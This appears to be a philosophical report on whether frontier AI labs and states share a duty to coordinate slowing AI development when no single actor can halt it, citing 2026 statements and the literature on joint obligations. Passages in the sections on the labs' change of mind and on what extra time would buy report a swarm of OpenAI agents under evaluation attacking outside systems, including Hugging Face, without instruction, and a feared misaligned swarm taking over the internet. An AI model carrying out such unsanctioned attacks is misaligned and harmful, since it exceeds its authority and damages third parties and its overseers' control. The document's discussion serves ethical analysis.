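# Collective obligations to coordinate slowing AI when no single actor can halt it

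## The AI race and the question it raises

A collective obligation is a moral duty that falls on several people or organisations together, rather than on any one of them. Philosophers have argued about such obligations since at least 1970, mostly using examples of small groups, such as strangers at an accident, parents on a beach, or passengers in a subway car. They disagree about whether people who have never organised themselves can owe anything as a group and, if so, what each person owes.

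A much larger example arose in 2026, when the heads of the leading companies building advanced artificial intelligence announced that AI development should slow down. More than a thousand employees had already signed a statement saying that competition pressures every company and every country not to slow down alone. If AI development ought to slow but nobody can slow it alone, it is hard to say who has a duty to slow it, or whether anyone does.

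### The labs and what they compete for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the work of building its successors. This report calls the companies that do this work labs. The three leading labs, all American, are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, compete with them. The research group Epoch AI, which scores models on a common index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. China's strength is its number of competitive labs. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China.

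The gap between leaders and followers limits how much time the leaders could gain by stopping on their own. Many followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were, on average, four months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. By that measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The gap may widen again. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could leave Chinese labs up to nine months behind.

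Distillation also makes these figures an uncertain guide to what would happen if the leaders stopped. The followers kept pace while the leaders kept releasing new models to learn from, and without those models they would probably progress more slowly.

The labs compete first of all for customers and capital. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue in late November at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Anthropic had committed $895 billion to computing power, and OpenAI $750 billion. A lab with bills of that size has to keep selling, and customers can move to whoever has the better model. Governments also have a stake. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the American labs race with the approval of a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China.

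Any lab could stop tomorrow, but the others would carry on. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', and that the same is true of countries. They argue that a lab that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. That last point is a little too strong. If the leading lab paused, the frontier would not advance until another lab caught up, and the remaining labs might slow down slightly because rivalry drives some of their speed. Nobody has measured either effect, but even a delay of weeks or months would not give one lab control over the field's pace.

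### Calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

The first prominent call for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

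This was a proposal for a pause, meaning a halt to building more capable AI, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. It would have left existing products and most AI research alone. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described a coordination problem in which the labs might like a pause but feel competitive pressure to continue. The institute suggested that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure, but no lab paused.

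The institute's next large appeal, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, went further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October 2025. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists signatories as far apart as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures.

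Unlike a pause, a ban forbids a kind of system and has no end date. The signatories disagreed about whether their statement called for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings have some basis, since the prohibition has no end date but can be lifted if certain conditions are met.

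People outside the labs had led the first two campaigns, but the third came from employees of the leading labs. On 28 July 2026 they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and so advance faster than people can understand or control it. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), 1,171 a day later, and 1,386 in a copy from 19 September. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

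Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without a halt, so that safety work can keep up. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require, so that the option would exist. This is not quite a request for pacing itself, although ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported it as one. Their reason was that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI said instead, in a personal comment, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Being unwilling is a weaker excuse than being unable, and people in the industry switch rather freely between the two.

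Then, on 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. New York time. An hour later Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote that "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

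In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and earlier that year a swarm of OpenAI's agents under evaluation had attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack, including the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, but by 2026 researchers could make use of the extra time.

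The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

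Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the other two depend on others. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei accepted that the democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, replied the same night by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to pace frontier development without waiting for government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, the episode was either a bid for regulation that suited them or an election stunt. The dare is a fair test of sincerity, since a lab can slow its own work whenever it likes. But it does not address the harder half of the problem, which is that a lab's restraint does not slow anyone else's work.

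### The beam and the strangers

Philosophers discuss a simpler version of this situation. A beam has fallen on a man in the street, and three strangers are standing nearby. The beam is too heavy for one or two people, but three could lift it easily and without risk. Most people would say the three of them ought to lift it.

The three strangers have a joint ability, which means they can do something together that none of them can do alone. They are an unorganised group, meaning several agents with no shared procedure for deciding what to do. A fire crew has such a procedure, so it is an organised group. An agent is something that can form aims, weigh reasons and act on them, and a duty or obligation is something an agent is morally required to do. If the strangers hold a single duty between them to lift the beam, that is a joint duty. A duty to organise is different because each stranger would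 hold it separately. It would require each of them to shout to the others, propose lifting on a count of three, and take hold of one end.

The claim that the three ought to lift the beam is different from the claim that each ought to help lift it. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, shows this with a similar rescue, involving a lifeboat and drifting children. Suppose each stranger dislikes the trapped man and would refuse to help whatever the others did. Then none of them can help lift the beam, because no one else will be lifting it, and so none breaks a duty to help. Yet it still seems true that the three ought to have lifted it. The group's duty does not depend on its members' willingness, because otherwise people could release themselves from any shared duty by all being equally callous.

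In the AI race, the strangers are labs and states. Each is an organised group, and Björnsson notes that many philosophers count corporations and states as moral agents. Together, however, they are not an organised group. In *Group Duties*, Stephanie Collins sorts groups by how their members relate and decide. She reserves the word "collective" for organised groups, and calls looser sets of agents coalitions if they share a goal and combinations if they do not. The American labs may have moved some way from combination towards coalition on 12 September, but they still have no procedure for deciding anything as one body, and the Chinese labs took no part.

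Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, doubt that conclusions about small rescues carry over to large problems such as global warming. In a small rescue, people know who the others are, see that every contribution counts and have no competing emergency. Once they have chosen a plan, it is obvious what each must do. The AI race falls between these cases. Its main actors are few and know one another well, but they do not agree on how much to slow or how to verify that others have slowed. A lab that keeps going while others hold back also stands to gain, unlike a bystander who leaves a man trapped under a beam.

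### Five claims that cannot all be true

Here "slow AI" means slowing the frontier as a whole, which is more than slowing one's own work. Each of these claims then looks plausible:

1. The actors in the AI race together ought to slow AI.
2. Only agents have duties.
3. The actors together are not an agent.
4. No one of them can slow AI alone.
5. No one has a duty to do what it cannot do.

If only agents have duties, and the actors together are not an agent, then the group cannot have a duty to slow AI. Its members do not have this duty individually either, because none of them can slow AI alone and no one has a duty to do what they cannot do. These premises imply that no one has a duty to slow AI, so anyone who thinks someone does has to reject or reinterpret at least one of them.

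Several philosophers drop the claim that only agents have duties. According to Björnsson, Bill Wringe thinks a group can have duties if it has the capacity to develop the features of an agent, even if it has not yet done so. Blomberg and Petersson hold that two or more agents can share a single obligation without forming another agent, provided that each can ask "What ought we do?" as well as "What ought I do?" Anne Schwenkenbecher defends joint duties on similar grounds, but ties them more closely to what each member is obliged to think through. Björnsson also thinks unorganised groups can have obligations, which he traces to moral demands on their members.

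Others hold that the actors can together be an agent. For Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, an agent is anything that can succeed by trying. Three strangers try to lift a beam when each acts on a willingness to lift if the others do. Sometimes they succeed, so together they are an agent, if a short-lived one. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, reaches a similar conclusion, starting from Virginia Held's 1970 argument that a random collection of people can be morally responsible. Schmid makes shared awareness of "our" action, rather than organisation, the core of acting together. On either view, the public declarations of September 2026 matter because they bear on whether the labs are ready to act and whether each knows that the others are.

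Collins keeps both claims about agency but rejects the first claim as it stands. In *Abilities and Obligations* she argues that a group can have an ability without being an agent, but that large unorganised groups, such as humanity or all carbon emitters, cannot bear obligations. Instead, each member has a duty to organise, by taking steps towards forming a group that can act. Once that group exists, it has the duty to act. On this view, "the labs and states ought to slow AI" is not yet literally true, but each lab and state already has a duty to organise.

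The claim that no one can slow AI alone is the easiest to challenge on the facts. It holds for any single lab but is much less secure for the United States, since every frontier model since 2023 in Epoch AI's data came from there. A government with authority over all the leading labs could slow the frontier by itself for roughly as long as the nearest foreign competitor took to catch up. Based on the figures above, that would be months, perhaps longer if the competitor depends on copying.

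Philosophers use "ought implies can" for the principle that no one has a duty to do what they cannot do. Rejecting this principle is harder to defend. A lone passer-by would then have a duty to lift a beam that takes three people to lift, and would do wrong by failing. Few would accept that. It is more promising to keep the principle and ask what a lab means by "cannot". A lab that would lose customers by slowing down is in a different position from someone who lacks the strength to lift a beam.

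The remaining option is to deny that AI ought to be slowed. Critics such as Sacks argue that a slowdown would only let adversaries catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but insists that some slowing is necessary. If a slowdown is only infeasible, the actors may still have a duty to make it feasible, but if it is undesirable, no one has a duty to bring it about and the other four claims are consistent.

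## Whether slowing AI down is a duty at all

A slower pace could be desirable without being anyone's duty, since nobody has to do every good thing. People who think labs and states owe the world a slowdown can give two reasons, which lead to different duties.

### Endangering people and failing to protect them

There are two reasons to think slowing AI down is a duty. The duty not to endanger forbids labs to impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to bear it. The duty to help prevent requires agents who can prevent a disaster together, without unreasonable sacrifice, to join in preventing it.

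The difference between a duty not to endanger people and a duty to help prevent harm matters most when others will not cooperate. A driver may not speed through a village just because other drivers do, and likewise each lab must not endanger people, whatever its rivals are doing. The duty to help prevent harm depends on what the helpers can achieve together. If it takes three strangers to lift a beam off someone and two walk away, the third cannot help by lifting alone. Similarly, if no rival would slow down, a lab's own restraint may prevent very little.

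A lab acting alone could meet the duty not to endanger others by building only systems it has good reason to think safe. If every lab did this, frontier development would slow without any agreement until someone could show that the next system was safe. Under the duty to help prevent danger, even a lab that had never endangered anyone would have to work to slow development elsewhere.

In the rescue examples, the strangers had nothing to do with the beam's fall, so the examples leave out the duty not to endanger others. The labs are building the technology that may do the harm. They are more like three builders who keep adding weight to a scaffold over a busy street after each has heard it creak. The builders ought to shore it up together, but each also ought to stop adding weight. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom complains as one of the people at risk. Haggstrom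 is 58 and writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Haggstrom lives to 65.

States mostly do not build frontier AI, but they have duties to protect people from others who might kill them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study in international law, argues that AI's possible threat to human existence obliges states to act even though scientists disagree about the nature of the threat. It also argues that developers are not less responsible just because their systems are too complex to predict. Developers know they cannot predict these systems, and going ahead despite a grave risk makes them more responsible.

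No plausible duty forbids every risk. Driving endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, yet few people conclude that driving is wrong. A duty not to endanger others must forbid only risks above some level. Nobody has settled what that level is for AI, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the question as unsolved. It also raises the problem of marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to the risk from existing ones. If each lab counts only the risk it adds, every lab may pass its own test while the total risk keeps growing.

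Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the acceptable risk of human extinction is far below 10%, which is roughly the chance that many experts give. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything. These figures are guesses about systems that did not yet exist. But even if 10% is ten times too high, a 1% risk is still far more than anyone tolerates from a power station.

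Nobody has asked the people at risk for their consent. Schneier and Sanders (2026) observe in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* that Americans say by a wide margin that AI is moving too fast. This makes it hard to argue that the public has quietly accepted the risk, although public opinion doesn't count as any individual's consent or refusal, and most of the people at risk live outside the United States.

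### Lives lost to delay

One argument against a slowdown is that people would die during the delay whom superintelligence might have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them.

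Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be one in three.

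The real choice is when to launch. If m is the share of people who die in an ordinary year and P is the current risk of catastrophe, waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, when it lowers P by more than m × (1 − P). That product is the share of people who would die during the wait but would have survived an immediate launch. Bostrom sets m at one in 40, so at a 20% risk, safety research would have to lower the risk by about two percentage points a year. With these assumptions, the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the risk starts very high and research is slow. Often the best plan is to move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the sick and the poor would gain the most from a faster launch.

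Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, answers with lower figures in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so the yearly death rate, m, is about 0.75%. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. On these figures, a delay is worthwhile if it removes between 0.1 and one percentage point of AI risk a year. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

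Much also depends on whether future generations count. Bostrom's models cover only people now alive, and he says they do not by themselves support any policy. He showed in 2003 that when future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who has refused, even to lengthen that patient's life, and certainly may not operate on a whole town because some residents asked. The dying could reply that they never agreed to wait, but medicine already makes people wait. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, recalls that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace uses the example to show that societies often slow valuable technologies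 out of caution, but it also shows how much harm caution can do.

The argument from economic growth is similar. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. If AI can replace human labour, it may raise growth rates tenfold or more and become the source of nearly all growth, so stopping it would be like stopping technology itself. This is a good objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to pacing, under which Amodei expects that "progress will still seem fast". Narrower AI systems might also deliver some of the benefits sooner, although Carlsmith warns advocates of restraint not to play down what people would lose.

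Another objection comes from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total effect on well-being. Utilitarians often favour delay because extinction would prevent all future generations from living, a far greater loss than a few years of progress. But while an asteroid would leave nothing behind, AI systems that wiped out humanity might build a civilisation of their own. If they were conscious and lived well, an impartial utilitarian could not treat the future as lost. The interests of people now alive would then carry more weight, and many of them would gain from faster AI development.

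Nobody knows whether AI systems that replaced humans would be conscious or have lives worth living. Even if they did, the duty not to endanger people does not depend on total well-being, just as someone who kills a family does not make up for it by moving an equally happy family into the house.

### What the extra time would buy

All these calculations depend on how much safety research would achieve during a delay. Amodei thinks it would have achieved little in 2023, because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively. He compares using them to study alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend, to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

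By September 2026 Amodei considered the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei had also come to worry that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

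Supporters of racing draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports their argument that alignment research needs the most capable models, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. But researchers will always be able to learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so by that reasoning the right time to slow down would never come. It makes more sense to slow down once researchers have more to learn from existing models than they can learn before dangerous ones arrive. That time has come if Amodei was right when he wrote in 2025 that developers did not understand how their own models worked and that AI was ahead of the research into it.

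Amodei's 2023 view is less convincing, because a pause is useful for more than research on models. Governments could have used one to develop laws and inspection methods, which do not require powerful models. However, Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need.

### Rivals abroad and incumbents at home

In November 2026 Amodei gave three reasons against stopping: AI's benefits are great, it is possible to build AI safely, and authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safety was impossible.

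Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the argument about rival states. It assumes that AGI is achievable soon, whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else, it matters greatly who that is, and rivals are racing or soon will be. Anyone who claims that a country morally ought to race, not just that racing would serve its interests, must also show that its victory would be much better for the world.

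They reply that a race endangers even the winner. Racing leaves less time for safety work, and a state that expects a rival to gain complete superiority has a reason to attack first. When one country races, others also become more likely to race.

Carlsmith agrees that racing is dangerous but thinks safety advocates have been too quick to dismiss the worry about authoritarian states. Permanent authoritarian rule is a possible outcome, and some kinds of slowdown would give up the democracies' lead. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, acknowledge the loss of the American lead as one of its drawbacks. The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to democracies slowing down alone for longer than their lead lasts, but a much weaker objection to a slowdown that also holds back their rivals.

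Other critics suspect the leading labs of wanting protection from competition. Doctorow (*AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, 2026) says the American giants would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from Chinese competition. Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) call the labs' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, "a ruse". Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Thompson (*Frontier Overhangs*, 2026) accepts that the labs may be sincere but thinks a slower pace would also benefit them strategically.

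Even if all of this is true, the duty could still exist. A factory owner who supports pollution limits because they would ruin a competitor may still be right about the pollution. These critics dispute who should set the pace. Karpf calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself, while Hanley and Rao propose their own way of organising safety talks.

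Government regulation would answer much of this objection. As Carlsmith points out, an aviation authority can approve aircraft without building any itself or reducing the number of manufacturers. No such neutral authority exists between states, and Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that enforcing it worldwide could give one country or coalition dangerous power. This worry is a reason to prefer the lightest limits that would work.

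### Duties under disagreement

Informed people disagree about nearly every number in these arguments, but someone could still have a duty before they agree. What an agent ought to do depends on its evidence, and this can differ from what would in fact be best. Suppose a doctor has three drugs for a painful skin disease. One will certainly relieve most of the symptoms. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and one would kill the patient, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. Giving the cure would in fact be best, but the doctor ought to give the drug that brings partial relief.

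If alignment turns out to be easy, full speed will have been best, but a lab has to act on the evidence it has now, including the judgement of its own scientists. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Given his view, OpenAI could hardly say that it had no reason to slow down. Sincere optimism would not excuse the company either if the evidence pointed the other way.

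Amodei objects to treating AI risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build AI. That is true, but it makes a lab's duty stricter, because a lab that could lower the risk by taking more time has to justify not taking that time.

A low enough estimate of the risk weakens the duty. If the total risk were 1%, a pause could reduce it by at most one percentage point. By Carlsmith's figures, that reduction would justify waiting little more than a year for the sake of people now alive, or at most ten years to protect civilisation as a whole. Carlsmith criticises advocates who want restraint even at such low risk without asking how quickly safety research would reduce the risk.

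Some of the disagreement is about moral questions, such as whether future generations count and whether consent matters more than life expectancy. People who hold a mistaken moral view still have the duty, just as callous people do. In practice, people with different moral views disagree more about how long to wait than about whether to wait. Bostrom, who counts only existing people, still often recommends a pause of months or a few years near the end. Carlsmith, who gives great weight to future generations, would expect a wise and well-coordinated world to hold back for several years.

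Disagreement about whether AI is dangerous weakens the duty to help prevent harm more than the duty not to endanger people. Whether a lab is endangering people depends on its own evidence, so a rival's optimism matters only if the rival has better evidence. But a rival that sees no danger is unlikely to slow down, so each sceptical lab reduces how much harm the others can prevent together.

The disagreement may narrow over time. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that people now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but will later be able to see it in existing systems. This assumes that progress is gradual. Even then, anyone who waits until the danger is obvious may have too little time to prepare.

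Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible has overwhelming reason to keep society's options open. Carlsmith also favours "building the brakes", so that people can slow AI if stronger evidence of danger appears. This is less demanding than an immediate slowdown, and even someone who puts the risk at a few per cent could accept it, provided the brakes were not themselves too costly or dangerous. But no single lab can build brakes for the whole field, so this duty would also fall on several actors together.

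## Whether a group with no way of deciding can have a duty

Labs and states can share a duty to build the means to slow AI only if they form a group that can have duties, and they have no way of making decisions together. Most work on whether such groups can have duties starts from an example that the American philosopher Virginia Held published in 1970.

### Bystanders in a subway car

Seven strangers are sitting apart in a subway car. The second smallest gets up, pushes the smallest to the floor, and beats and strangles the victim in front of the rest. Five minutes later the victim is dead. None of the other five could have overpowered the attacker alone, but two or more acting together almost certainly could have, without serious injury.

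Held thought the five were responsible together for failing to step in. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, points out that in this example they had none of the usual excuses. Any reasonable person would want the attack to stop, and it was clear what had to happen, since it hardly mattered who held the attacker's arms and who sat on the legs.

Held made another claim about cases in which the right action is not obvious. Suppose the three strangers from the earlier example suspect that moving the beam will bring down the wall behind it. It would be unfair to blame them for not lifting it, but if they never confer, they may be responsible for failing to become a group that could work out what to do. Petersson (2007) explains in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* that, on this view, a group cannot excuse itself by saying it had no way of deciding, because failing to create one may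 be what it did wrong.

The AI race is more like Held's example of the beam under the unsafe wall than her example of the subway car. Labs and states would have to agree on how far to slow, which systems to cover and how to check on one another, and reasonable people disagree about all of these questions. Held's view therefore gives more support to blaming them for failing to organise than for failing to slow down.

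Petersson also reports two early doubts. Stanley Bates objected in 1971 that the groups in Held's examples all have at least an informal way of deciding, so they are less random than she supposed. David Copp, replying to a later philosopher who shared Held's view, argued that a group cannot be responsible for failing to act unless it has the features it would need to act.

One response to these doubts is to hold each passenger individually responsible for not rousing the others. Schmid (2017), in *Holding Random Collections Collectively Responsible*, thinks this leaves a gap, because people are blamed for not starting a rescue but nobody is blamed for the fact that no rescue happened. One passenger may have pleaded with the rest and done nothing wrong, yet the victim still died because five people together did not help. Schmid argues that only blaming them together covers that failure.

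A group might conceivably deserve blame without having had a duty, since blame concerns past conduct and duty concerns future conduct. Lawford-Smith disagrees because she thinks it is unfair to hold anyone accountable for something they had no obligation to avoid. If she is right, the five passengers deserve blame as a group only if they had a duty as a group. They would therefore not deserve it if no such group can have duties.

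### The agency objection

Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith have both made an argument of that kind. Its premises are short:

1. A duty must be able to guide its holder in deciding what to do.
2. Only an agent can decide what to do.
3. A group with no shared procedure for deciding is not an agent.

It follows that a group with no shared procedure for making decisions cannot have a duty, because it cannot take the duty into account. Each person in a crowd can consider a duty to help when deciding what to do, but the crowd itself cannot. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins accepts that this seems to leave nobody to hold the duty.

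Collins later defended the link between duties and decisions with an argument about praise, which Björnsson sets out in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*. Someone who fulfils a duty, rather than just happening to do what it requires, deserves moral praise. Deserving praise requires acting for the reasons that made the act right, and acting for those reasons requires making a decision. Whatever has duties must be able to fulfil them, so it must also be able to make decisions.

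Lawford-Smith also has a practical worry that if the duty falls on something that cannot act, no one learns what to do. Writers on climate change and poverty often say that "we" must mobilise, or that humanity must act, and she asks who "we" are.

She allows that such statements can sometimes be shorthand for a duty of each member. If a supermarket will stop handing out plastic bags unless a customer complains, "the customers should not complain" means that each customer should not complain. If every donation to a charity that buys mosquito nets protects a few more people, "the world should give" means that everyone should give something.

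Slowing AI does not fully fit either pattern. If one lab that carries on can advance AI as far as the rest would have, a single refusal spoils the slowdown, as a single complaint does in the supermarket. But a customer gives up nothing by keeping quiet, whereas a lab that slows while a rival refuses gives up its position. If each lab's restraint slows the field a little, slowing AI is more like the mosquito nets, but no one knows how much difference one lab would make. "The labs ought to slow AI" therefore seems to mean more than "each lab ought to slow its own work".

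One possible reply to the objection is that a group needs no procedure because its view is the sum of its members' views. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has suggested something like this. Petersson answers with a puzzle that Philip Pettit and others have studied. For example, three labs might each support a pause only if the next models are too dangerous to build now and a pause would make them safer, both conditions being required.

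| | Too dangerous now? | Would a pause help? | Supports a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab B | Yes | No | No |
| Lab C | No | Yes | No |

Suppose most labs think the models are too dangerous and most think a pause would help, but most also oppose a pause. If the labs vote on the first two questions separately, they pause, but if they vote on the pause itself, they carry on. What they have decided as a group therefore depends on the rule for combining their opinions, and the real labs do not have one.

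The puzzle is good evidence that the labs have not decided anything together, but it does not show that they have no duty to decide. Lawford-Smith admits that her position has an uncomfortable result. If twenty witnesses let someone be beaten to death, she can regret the suffering and criticise each witness for not trying to organise, but she will not call the suffering avoidable, because no agent had control over it. By the same reasoning, if unorganised labs and states raced into a disaster that they could have prevented by cooperating, nobody could call it avoidable, which most people would find very hard to accept.

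Lawford-Smith has two possible replies to Held's subway car example. Perhaps shared social norms already organise the passengers well enough to make them an agent, so they can have a duty. Or perhaps a full list of what each passenger should do leaves nothing out. She is more confident of the second reply. She notes that she could concede that unorganised groups have duties in very few cases, but she prefers to say that they never do.

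### Combinations, coalitions and collectives

Much depends on what counts as organised. In *The Tripartite Model*, the opening chapter of *Group Duties*, Collins (2019) sets exact conditions for her three kinds of group: collectives, coalitions and combinations.

Members of a collective are committed, at least tacitly, to accepting the results of a shared decision procedure. This procedure draws on what members say and do but is distinct from the way any of them decides alone. It must be reasonably consistent and able to take moral considerations into account. Carrying out the group's decisions also requires members to act in ways that count as the group's actions as well as their own. For example, a teacher who doubts the theory of evolution but teaches it because the curriculum requires it is acting for the state.

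Even three friends who settle their plans by talking can meet all the conditions. They may decide on something that none of them wants, such as pizza, if each wrongly thinks the others would like it. States that invade a country together can also form a collective, and so can companies that fix prices.

The members of a coalition, such as environmentalists, openly share a goal and tend to respond to one another in pursuing it, but they have no shared procedure for making decisions. Members need not know one another or even live at the same time. Collins counts Isaac Newton and Stephen Hawking as members of one coalition for scientific discovery.

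The members of a coalition must all have the same goal. Two tennis players share the goal of playing tennis, but they don't share the goal of winning, because each wants a different player to win. Bankers who each care only about saving their own bank are not a coalition.

Every other group, including humanity, the people in a pub and the international community, is a combination. Combinations can become coalitions, and coalitions can become collectives, as protest movements often do.

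According to Collins, a group can have a duty of its own only if it is a collective. Each member then has a "membership duty" to use their role to help the group do what it should. When people say that a coalition or a combination has a duty, she takes them to mean that each member has a "coordination duty" to respond to the others in ways that help to bring about the result. In 2012, the UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon said that the international community must bring peace to Syria. On Collins's view, he could have meant that each state had to take steps towards peace, but not that all the world's states together had a single duty.

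Coordination duties work differently in coalitions and combinations, the two kinds of unorganised group. Members of a coalition can start from the best pattern of action for all of them, assume that the others will do their parts, and do their own. In a combination nobody can safely assume that, so each member has to decide what to do based on what the others are likely to do. Collins expects coordination duties to achieve more in coalitions. It therefore matters in practice whether rival labs share a goal, even if they have no duty as a group either way.

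### Acting rightly without deciding

In a commentary on *Group Duties* in the *Journal of Social Ontology*, Gunnar Björnsson challenges the claim that acting for the right reasons requires a decision. In his example, a stranger leaves a wallet on the seat next to Fara, who is destitute, and she never considers keeping it. Out of real concern for the owner, she has fulfilled her duty not to take the money, but it seems wrong to say that she decided not to take it.

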